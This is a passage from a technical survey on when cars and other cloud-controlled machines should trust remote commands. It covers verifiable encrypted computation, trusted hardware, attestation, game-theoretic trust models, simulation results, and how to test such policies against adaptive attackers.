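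The test used a small wheeled robot that a workstation steered over Wi-Fi. One decoy added 3.2 milliseconds on average, and the control period was 150 milliseconds. After 30 seconds, the attacker began to return the same result for the real question and the decoy. The robot detected this at once and stopped. Such quick detection was partly luck, since the attack had an even chance of passing at that step, but the chance of passing for a whole second is below 1%.

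That method works if the cloud starts each calculation from a state that the device sends along. Many controllers have memory, such as a running total of past errors, and keep it in the cloud. Schlor and Allgöwer (2026), in *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control*, solve this case for linear controllers that are stable:

1. The device makes several copies of its real measurement signal.
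2. It adds several *challenge signals*, which are sine waves with secret frequencies.
3. It shuffles all the signals into a secret order, encrypts them and sends them to the cloud. The encryption is random, so two copies of the same number look different.
4. The cloud runs the controller on every signal in parallel.
5. The device decrypts the answers. It accepts the command only if all the copies give the same answer and every challenge gives the right one.

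The device can work out the right answers with little computation, because a stable linear controller only changes a sine wave's height and shifts it in time, by amounts the device knows for each frequency. The device also sends a matching starting state with each challenge, so the controller's output is the expected sine wave from the first step.

To change the command unnoticed, an attacker has to alter all the real copies and none of the challenges. With *n*_r copies and *n*_c challenges, the chance of guessing right is one divided by the number of ways to choose *n*_r signals out of *n*_r + *n*_c. For a given total, this chance is lowest when the signals are split as evenly as possible between copies and challenges. It is one in 252 with five of each, but one in 10 with one copy and nine challenges. With ten of each, it falls to one in 184,756.

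If the device reshuffles the signals *k* times, the attacker has to guess right every time, and the chance of doing so is the chance of one right guess raised to the *k*th power. Stabile and colleagues' method can reshuffle at every step, but Schlor and Allgöwer's can do so only when the device re-encrypts or resets the controller's memory. An attacker who guesses right once can send any command until the next reshuffle. In a car, that may be long enough to cause a crash, so the designer should judge the risk by the chance of a single right guess.

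Replaying old answers always fails, because the sine waves do not repeat at times the attacker can predict. A subtler attack changes the controller's response at only some frequencies. It works if none of the challenges falls in the altered range, and Schlor and Allgöwer do not give the probability of this. They recommend placing a secret challenge near the frequencies at which the machine is easiest to destabilise.

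With five copies and five challenges, the device encrypts and decrypts ten numbers at each step instead of one and makes nine comparisons. The cloud needs almost no extra time, since it can process the signals together. The paper contains no experiment, but at the robot's 3.2 milliseconds per extra signal, nine extra signals would add about 29 milliseconds. That is a large part of the 100 milliseconds between commands for a car that receives ten a second.

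An honest cloud never causes a false alarm if it calculates exactly. But some important encryption schemes calculate only approximately, so the device has to allow small differences, and an attacker can keep its changes small enough to go undetected. Schlor and Allgöwer leave the size of these approximation errors to later work. Encrypted multiplication also takes a lot of computation because the encrypted numbers grow with each multiplication, as *Safety and Security* (2026) explains. This makes complex controllers harder to run on encrypted data.

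The larger limitation is that the check shows only that the cloud applied the agreed formula to the numbers it received. If an attacker changed the formula before the carmaker approved it, or if a sensor in the car sends false data, the cloud can calculate correctly and still steer the car off the road. The car also gains little from outsourcing a simple linear formula, which its own computer could evaluate with far less work than ten encryptions. It mostly needs the cloud for information such as a warning of ice beyond the next bend, which isn't calculated from the car's own measurements. The method fits better where the owner of a controller wants to keep its design off the devices.

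### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates so that software elsewhere on the chip cannot read or change what happens inside. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses one to protect a small check on a device's controller. The main controller stays outside, where it can be updated. The protected part stores the sensor readings and the controller's settings and checks the output. If the output is wrong, it switches to a second controller that has no network connection.

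The check works because a well-designed control loop approaches its target within a narrowing band. The protected part can calculate the band's width in advance from the design. If the output leaves the band or arrives too late, the backup takes over.

One example is an anti-lock braking system, which controls how much the wheels slip. In a simulated stop from 126 km/h to 18 km/h, the slip target was changed from its correct value of 0.12.

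| Slip target set by the attacker | Extra braking distance without the check | Time until detection | Extra braking distance with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 m | 0.88 s | 0.69 m |
| 0.5 | 8.99 m | 0.29 s | 1.32 m |
| 0.9 | 27.81 m | 0.18 s | 0.99 m |

On a low- to mid-range processor, the check takes 27 microseconds if the bounds come from a stored table, which is about 0.5% of the 5 milliseconds available in each cycle. If the processor calculates the bounds each time, the check takes 502 microseconds, or about 10% of the available time.

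Longari and colleagues see no need to act on tampering that stays inside the band, since the brakes still work properly there. But an attacker who knows the check will choose the change that does the most damage before detection, which in their tests was the moderate change to 0.5 rather than the extreme one. The design also assumes that the sensor data are genuine. If the speed reading is false, even a protected check will accept the wrong braking force.

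In a car that takes commands from the cloud, the protected area is a natural place for the local controller, the limit on low-risk commands and the trust rate. An attacker in the cloud then cannot switch off the rules that limit its influence, as long as updates to the protected area come through another channel.

Trusted hardware can also protect the cloud's side. Naseri, Lucia and colleagues (2021), in *On Securing Cloud-hosted Cyber-physical Systems Using Trusted Execution Environments*, ran a cloud controller inside Intel's SGX, a protected area for server software, and tried it on a testbed. This makes a takeover harder, but Stabile and colleagues point out that later attacks on SGX showed that the hardware is vulnerable too.

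### Attestation and the age of evidence

Attestation lets a computer prove what software it is running, but an attacker may take over just after the proof is made. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) describes this gap in networks of small devices, where an attacker may compromise a device after it passes its check but before the network acts on the result.

The older a proof is, the farther a moving vehicle has travelled since it was made. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studied an emergency vehicle that sends a roadside computer a request to change a traffic light. The vehicle was simulated, but the roadside computer and its security chip were real. The computer renewed its proof every 2 seconds, and a vehicle at 110 km/h covers 61 metres in that time.

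A decision is accepted only if its proof is valid, recent enough, and in time for the vehicle to use. In tests, the proof could be no older than the time left before the vehicle arrived. Of 60 combinations of speed, distance and age of proof, 46 passed. At 110 km/h, the vehicle has to send its request 78 metres ahead to be safe from an outdated proof. If the computer renews its proof only every 10 seconds, the distance rises to 323 metres.

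In Nikou and colleagues' setup, the computer that used the result of the check was also the one being checked, so an attacker who controlled it could ignore a bad result. They suggest placing the verifier on another machine or letting the traffic light check for itself. With a cloud service, likewise, the car, or a third party that the attacker does not control, has to check the proof.

A valid proof also does not rule out an intruder who uses the genuine software with stolen credentials. Ali and colleagues list compromised credentials and unsafe model updates among the ways a cloud failure can reach a physical machine, and neither involves an incorrect calculation.

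### What a check is worth

A command detector reduces the car's loss from obeying to (1 − *β*)*L* and its gain to (1 − *α*)*G*, which raises the trust threshold from 0.1 to 0.35. For an attacker who can only alter the calculation, verified computation with five copies and five challenges divides *L* by 252 and raises the threshold to 0.97.

As a check improves, most of the remaining loss soon comes from attacks it does not cover. Suppose one attacker in three can replace the controller itself, so that the cloud correctly calculates a harmful command. The average loss is then about 3 instead of 9, and the threshold is about 0.25, which is already the value of *p*. More challenge signals would hardly raise the threshold, since almost all of the remaining loss comes from the replaced controllers.

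Attestation mainly changes *p* by shortening takeovers. In the original example, an attacker needs to stay half a month on average to recover the cost of getting in. Suppose attestation reveals 80% of takeovers within a day, the defender then resets the service at once, and scheduled monthly resets end the rest. A takeover then lasts 0.13 months on average, earns the attacker 0.25 and costs 1. The defender could space its scheduled resets four and a half months apart and still make takeovers unprofitable. It still needs scheduled resets, because without them the other 20% of takeovers would never end.

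Whether a check is worth using depends on how good security already is. The table compares the running example with and without the 80%/5% detector, after attackers have adjusted.

| Cost of a takeover | Car's gain per command without the detector | Car's gain per command with the detector | Value of the detector per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

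In the last row, *p* is only 0.005, and the car should obey even after an alarm, so the carmaker would be paying for a detector that never changes a decision. In the first row, the detector helps the car as much as making takeovers 13 times as expensive. If attackers learn to evade it and it catches only half of their commands, it helps as much as making takeovers about three times as expensive.

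## Testing a trust policy

The rules for trusting a cloud service depend on estimates of costs, payoffs and attackers' behavior, and some of these estimates will be wrong. A designer therefore has to test how a rule performs when the attacker or the machine does not behave as the model assumes. Pawlick and colleagues tested strategic trust in a simulation of two vehicles.

### Two vehicles and six measurements

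The vehicles have to settle into and hold a formation, with the first at position 4, the second at −4, and both pointing straight ahead. They estimate their positions and headings with a Kalman filter that uses six measurements. Two come from a camera on the first vehicle and a range finder on the second, which the vehicles always trust because they are local. The other four come from the cloud services in the four-service example, which report a satellite position and a compass heading for each vehicle. The vehicles always trust the compasses too, which leaves the two position services as targets.

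An attacker who controls a position service adds a bias to its reports. A report is high-risk if it differs from the filter's prediction by more than 10 units. Pawlick and colleagues ran each of six conditions ten times and scored every run by its quadratic control cost, so a lower score is better. The medians below come from their list of individual runs.

| Condition | Average cost | Median cost | Lowest and highest cost |
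|---|---|---|---|
| Large biases, always trusted | 191,463 | 157,775 | 97,460 to 425,520 |
| Large biases, rejected | 42,531 | 42,493 | 42,088 to 42,910 |
| Small biases, trusted | 93,448 | 93,250 | 50,740 to 125,480 |
| Small biases, frequent compromise, trusted | 923,300 | 245,150 | 94,400 to 4,182,600 |
| Small biases, frequent compromise, untrusted | 133,043 | 135,470 | 119,700 to 144,090 |
| Small biases, frequent compromise, partly trusted | 136,873 | 137,805 | 122,790 to 151,470 |

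The attacker holds the second position service 3% of the time in the first three conditions and 10% in the fourth and fifth, where new malware has lowered the cost of taking it over. With unchanged values and reset costs, the FlipIt formula implies that this cost fell by 70%. The partly trusted runs assume the same malware, but Pawlick and colleagues do not give the attacker's share for them. Under their theory, it should be below 10%, because the attacker strikes less often when the vehicles trust the service only some of the time.

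Large biases are dangerous if the vehicles trust them. In one run, the vehicles came within about 4 units of each other, half the intended distance. Rejecting high-risk reports gives the best result in the table, but only if the attacker keeps sending reports that the vehicles reject. A sensible attacker would switch to small biases, so the threshold's real benefit is the drop from 191,463 to 93,448.

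When compromise becomes frequent, the same policy fails. The vehicles turn sharply in different directions and nearly collide. Ignoring the second position service lowers the average from 923,300 to 133,043, and trusting the service some of the time lowers the average to 136,873. Pawlick and colleagues describe both as improvements by a factor of at least six. They call the runs without trust a test against a strategic attacker and the runs with partial trust a test against a nonstrategic one. These labels seem reversed, because only a nonstrategic attacker would keep attacking a service that the vehicles ignore.

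Partial trust did no better than distrust. The difference of 3,830 is smaller than its standard error of about 4,100, with ten runs each. The theory predicts this, since a device mixes trust and distrust only when both are equally good for it.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the trust threshold. If the vehicles ignore the second service, it doesn't matter how often an attacker holds it, so the cost of distrust should be about 133,000 at any probability of compromise. The cost of trust is lower than that at a probability of 0.03 and higher at 0.10. A straight line between the two averages puts the break-even probability at about 0.033, and one between the medians puts it at about 0.049. The choice of average or median therefore affects the policy as well as the size of the reported improvement.

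### Average, median and worst run

Two of the ten runs with frequent compromise and full trust account for 73% of the group's total cost, so the comparison with distrust depends heavily on how the designer treats those two runs.

| Measure over the ten runs | Trusted | Untrusted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest run | 4,182,600 | 144,090 | 29 |
| Average | 923,300 | 133,043 | 6.9 |
| Average without the costliest run | 561,156 | 131,816 | 4.3 |
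| Equivalent cost, utility with *β* = 0.000001 | 486,000 | 133,000 | 3.7 |
| Median | 245,150 | 135,470 | 1.8 |
| Equivalent cost, utility with *β* = 0.00001 | 227,000 | 133,000 | 1.7 |

The two utility rows show equivalent costs, calculated by converting each run's cost to a utility with the exponential formula that *iSTRICT* uses for the device's payoff, averaging the utilities, and converting the average back to a cost. With the larger *β*, a run that costs one million has almost the same utility as one that costs four million, so a few very costly runs hardly affect the result. The sixfold improvement is in average cost, which the device in the game does not minimise unless *β* is very small.

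The average is still the right starting point for a carmaker because the total harm across a fleet is the average harm per drive multiplied by the number of drives. The median can miss harm that occurs on fewer than half of drives, so a policy that causes a crash on four drives out of ten can have the same median harm as one that never causes a crash.

However, ten runs give a poor estimate of an average that depends on rare events. The standard error of the 923,300 average is about 435,000. The size of the largest costs also means little, because the simulated vehicles follow linear equations that hold only for small angles, and their costs keep growing after real vehicles would have collided.

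It would be more informative to count collisions, give each one a fixed penalty, and average the other runs separately. If the three trusted runs above one million count as collisions, the collision rate is 30%, but with only ten runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

None of the ten partly trusted runs went badly, but that is compatible with a disaster in up to a quarter of all runs. To show with 95% confidence that disasters happen in fewer than one run in a thousand, a designer needs about 3,000 runs without one. Each step of the control loop took less than 0.0002 seconds on Pawlick and colleagues' computer, so 3,000 runs of 100 steps would take about a minute.

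### What kind of attack the simulation contains

The attacker's biases appear as separate spikes within a run, so control of a service switches many times between attacker and defender during one drive. In FlipIt, a takeover lasts for days or months. With takeovers that long, an attacker who holds the service 10% of the time would control every report on one drive in ten and none on the others.

The timing of false reports makes a large difference. Suppose a car uses position reports with a threshold of 0.15 m and a filter that also uses the camera. If one report in ten is false, at random, the car corrects each error before the next one arrives. If all the reports are false on one drive in ten, the error on that drive builds up to 0.15 m and stays there. The average squared error is about seven times as high in the second case, although *p* is the same. A test should therefore keep the attacker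 in control for as long as FlipIt predicts.

The threshold in the simulation is also generous. If position reports use the same units as the formation, a report can be wrong by more than the distance between the vehicles and still count as low-risk. Pawlick and colleagues do not compare thresholds. A tighter one might have made the second position service worth trusting even at *p* = 0.10.

### The glucose-control study

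Pawlick and Zhu applied strategic trust to glucose control in 2017, with an advanced persistent threat as the attacker. According to Ge and Zhu, the model combines FlipIt and a signalling game as the car model does, and the Gestalt Nash equilibrium describes the steady state. Their account includes no blood sugar figures, so it is evidence for the model's structure but not for how much the model helps patients.

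A test with an insulin pump has to be scored differently from a test with a car. A quadratic cost penalizes errors in both directions equally, so with a target of 6 millimoles per litre, blood sugars of 3 and 9 would get the same penalty. But a value of 3 needs treatment at once, while 9 is common after a meal. The test should count dangerously low values separately, as a test of a car should count collisions.

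The pump's fallback is also weaker than the car's. A car that stops obeying the cloud can steer back to the middle of the lane, but a pump that stops dosing cannot remove the insulin it has already injected, which goes on acting for hours. The simulation therefore has to run for several hours after each false command, with meals and exercise included, to show whether the local controller recovered in time.

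### Choosing the policies to compare

A test of a trust policy needs at least three baselines. The first always trusts the cloud, which shows how much harm the attacker can do. The second never trusts it, which shows what the device can achieve alone. The third accepts every low-risk signal and rejects every high-risk one, without estimating *p*. If strategic trust does not outperform this third baseline, the designer does not need to model the attacker.

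Pawlick and colleagues included versions of all three, but not in every condition. For example, they ran the untrusted case only with frequent compromise. They did not include a safety filter, which limits the damage from any command, whoever sent it, and may be the strongest alternative for a car that can locate itself.

Detectors that look at more than one measurement at a time can improve on the simple threshold. Anand and colleagues list several, including CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of the innovations, subtracts a fixed allowance at each step and raises an alarm when the sum gets too large. Suppose the allowance is 0.05 m and the alarm level is 0.5 m. An attacker whose reports always exceed the prediction by 0.15 m passes the simple threshold, but the running sum grows by 0.10 m per report and triggers the alarm at the fifth report, after half a second. To stay hidden for long,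 the attacker has to keep the average excess at or below 0.05 m, which moves the estimate only a third as fast. The allowance has to be large enough that ordinary noise does not cause constant alarms, so the test should compare detectors at equal false-alarm rates.

### Letting the attacker respond

Each policy should be tested against attackers in three stages. In the first, the attacker behaves as it did before the policy existed. In the second, it changes how often it attacks, and in the third, it also changes its method. With the command detector from the running example, the car gained 0.26 per command in the first stage and 0.81 in the second, when attackers attacked less often, but it lost 0.74 in the third, when they had learned to evade the detector. Anyone who stopped testing after the second stage would have recommended a policy that fails in the third.

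For the third stage, the usual benchmark is an attacker who knows the whole system and looks for the most harmful attack that raises no alarm. Anand and colleagues also mention studies in which the attacker accepts some risk of detection. This variant suits a car, because an attacker who needs only one crash may not mind being noticed afterwards. An attacker who knows the system fully and can alter both the measurements and the commands can hide an attack from any such detector.

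Testing against weaker attackers is also worthwhile, since real ones may not find the best attack. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) describes earlier work on power systems that sorts attackers into those who choose at random, those who follow a simple rule, and those who solve the full optimisation problem. A policy tuned to the third group can do worse than expected against the first, for example if it relies on attackers losing interest when the cars trust signals less.

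### Making the estimates wrong on purpose

A policy that looks safe at the estimated values can fail if those estimates are slightly wrong. The FlipIt analysis showed how a 5% error in the attacker's value can make takeovers profitable. If a takeover costs the attacker 5, that error raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.51, and a car that gained 0.5 per command by obeying loses 4.1 instead.

Resetting the service 10% more often, as suggested there, would prevent this for only 0.02 a month. A designer who tested the policy only at the estimated values would not discover the need for the extra resets.

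The test should vary the attacker's value and cost, the defender's costs, and the device's gain and loss, first one at a time and then together. Halving and doubling each is a reasonable start, but the attacker's value should have a wider range because nobody can observe it. For each combination, the designer records whether the policy does better than never trusting. A policy that does much better at the estimated values but worse in a third of the other cases is probably a poorer choice than one that does slightly better in almost every case.

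If a takeover lasts much longer than a drive, the designer can simulate drives with an honest service and drives with an attacker separately, then combine the two averages with weights 1 − *p* and *p*. This avoids repeating every simulation for each value of *p*. It also lets the designer include as many attacked drives as needed, whereas only about 30 of 1,000 random drives at *p* = 0.03 would involve an attacker.

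The results should include the average loss and the worst loss that a hidden attacker can cause, so that the designer can judge whether the policy is worthwhile on average and acceptable in the worst case. If the worst case is a collision, the designer should tighten the limit on low-risk signals before looking at the average.

### Delay

The control-step time that *iSTRICT* reports covers only the computation on a laptop. Commands from a real service also take time to cross a network and pass any checks. Anand and colleagues note that cryptographic protection can add delays and rounding errors, which can make a control loop unstable.

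In the running example, suppose the cloud takes over the steering completely, using the same rule as the local controller, while the car travels at 10 metres per second. With a delay of about half a second between the measurement and the steering, the car swings from side to side instead of returning to the middle of the lane, and with a longer delay the swings grow. At 20 metres per second with the same gains, a delay of a quarter of a second is enough to cause this swinging. A service that sends only slow commands, such as a shift before roadworks, can tolerate more delay, but the information becomes outdated as the delay grows.

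The test should apply delays measured on a real network, including the worst ones, to both the honest service and the attacker. Delay reduces the gain from obeying an honest command, which lowers the trust threshold. An attacker who can slow the network without taking over the service can therefore make a policy worse than never trusting, even if *p* is zero.

### Trials on hardware

Simulations leave out whatever their designers did not think of, such as a motor that sticks or a clock that drifts. Several components of a trust policy have run on real machines. Stabile and colleagues checked a cloud's calculations while the cloud steered a small robot, and Jäger and colleagues tested their monitor on a delivery robot. These trials tested whether a check works when something goes wrong, but not whether attackers change their behaviour in response to a policy, which is what strategic trust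 adds.

Pawlick pointed out a similar gap in a 2018 review of game-theoretic work on deception in cybersecurity. Test implementations existed in physical security but not in cybersecurity. He suggested that people may be wary of defences that depend on secrecy, that security analysts are in short supply, and that the problems require psychology, criminology and models of what attackers want.

According to Harvard SEAS's *Do you trust me*, the roboticist Stephanie Gil and collaborators want each machine to give the data it receives from others a trust value between 0 and 1, called *cy-trust*. The value depends on sensor readings, context, network behaviour and past experience, and it determines how strongly the data influence the machine's decisions. In a fleet of shared cars, the others might ignore a vehicle with a low value. Gil's group is already running experiments. Unlike strategic trust,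 cy-trust judges data by clues and past behaviour, so it is vulnerable to an attacker who behaves well until the attack.

For the car, a sensible order would be to test the complete policy first on a simulator connected to the real steering computer, then on a small vehicle, and then on a closed track, with a separate team playing the attacker at each stage. The team should know the policy, choose its own attacks, and be rewarded for causing harm without being noticed. Without that reward, it has no reason to wait patiently the way real attackers do.

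### Whether players find the equilibrium

The estimates of *p* assume that the attacker and the defender reach an equilibrium. In 2015, Pawlick and colleagues called for a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge to the Gestalt equilibrium, but *iSTRICT* presented its adaptive algorithm without such a guarantee. Other researchers have studied how players learn in each of the two games separately.

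*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* proves that players in a signalling game about decoy computers converge to the equilibrium that is best for the defender if they learn by *fictitious play* and the defender varies the share of decoys slightly around its best value. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will keep acting as it has on average, and chooses the best response to that average. The paper's tests of the result are numerical. The proof does not carry over to the car's game, because the attacker there is the sender. In the decoy game the attacker is the receiver, who decides whether to attack a computer after seeing how active it looks.

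The same learning rule can be applied to the version of the running example in which the service is worth 1 a month to the defender even without steering, so that the equilibrium trust rate is one in seven and *p* is 0.10. At each policy review, the car obeys if the average *p* so far is at most 0.10 and refuses otherwise. The attacker and the defender respond to the share of reviews at which the car has obeyed. The averages approach the equilibrium, but slowly. The car obeys after the first review, refuses after the next 18, obeys after the next five, and then refuses again. With one review a year, the first run of refusals would last 18 years, longer than most cars. A proof that learning converges is therefore of little use to a designer unless it also shows how fast.

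Research on learning in FlipIt mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, Greige and Chin (2020) trained a defender that finds out when its opponent last moved only when it makes a move of its own. The defender's score rose to the maximum against an opponent that moved at fixed intervals, and it also did well against one that moved at random intervals. An attacker could use the same method to learn a carmaker's regular reset schedule.

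Such a program adapts to one opponent over many games, but a carmaker does not know which attacker it will face. In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) trained a defender against a mixture of five scripted attackers. One attacked at fixed intervals, one attacked in bursts, one became more likely to attack the longer it had waited, and two checked who was in control before acting. A game lasted 100 steps. A player gained 1 point for each step in control, lost 2 for a takeover or reset, and lost 1 for checking who held the resource. During training, the researchers repeatedly tested the defender against all five attackers and gave it more practice against the ones it found hardest.

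| Defender | Average reward against the five attackers |
|---|---|
| Separate specialist trained for each attacker | 40.0 |
| Trained on the mixture, aiming to hold the resource at least 50% of the time | 31.1 |
| Trained on the mixture, aiming for at least 70% | 27.4 |
| Trained on one attacker after another | 23.2 |
| Best scripted defender | 13.8 |

The defender in the third row earned a lower reward than the one in the second, but it held the resource 81% of the time, compared with 76%. For a car that depends on the service, the extra control may matter more than the lower reward. Even so, the attacker held the resource 19% of the time, well above the car's trust threshold of 0.1.

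These scores are far better than the equilibrium predicts. With equal values and costs, the FlipIt formulas predict that both players move once every four steps, hold the resource half the time and earn nothing after costs. The trained defenders did better because the scripted attackers do not look for a best response. The results therefore show how well a defender can exploit a scripted attacker, but give little evidence of how it would do against one that also learns.

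Cadet and colleagues also tested the defenders against attackers they had not met in training, which were the same kinds of script with different settings, such as longer intervals. Here too the averages hide failures. The defender trained on one attacker after another earned 14.2 on average but lost 19.0 against an attacker with longer bursts. A defender trained equally on all five attackers lost 11.0 against the same attacker. The experiments use a single resource and equal costs for both sides, and involve no physical machine that could be damaged.

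*CyGym*, by Lanier and Vorobeychik, simulates a company network with software flaws from a public United States database. The attacker and the defender both learn. Each side starts with a few simple strategies, and the program repeatedly adds a strong response to the other side's current mix of strategies. The simulation includes attacks on unknown flaws. Both sides know how likely such flaws are, but only the attacker knows which ones it has. The simulation also counts the work the company loses when the defender takes computers offline.

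Lanier and Vorobeychik applied the simulator to Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that has been breaking into critical infrastructure in the United States since at least 2021. The resulting strategies tended to do better than simple rules for both attacker and defender. Of the published methods, this one is the closest fit for testing a trust policy, because the attacker can respond to each new defence. A designer could add the car as a third player that decides which commands to obey, with the control cost as its payoff.

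Programs that learn over thousands of games are a poor substitute for people. A real attacker may make only a handful of takeovers in a career, too few to learn from averages, and may attack for reasons the payoffs don't include. A useful experiment would have people play both sides for money, with hidden moves and a device that announces its trust rate, to test whether attackers slow down when the device trusts less. If they do not, the designer should estimate *p* from intrusion records rather than from the equilibrium.
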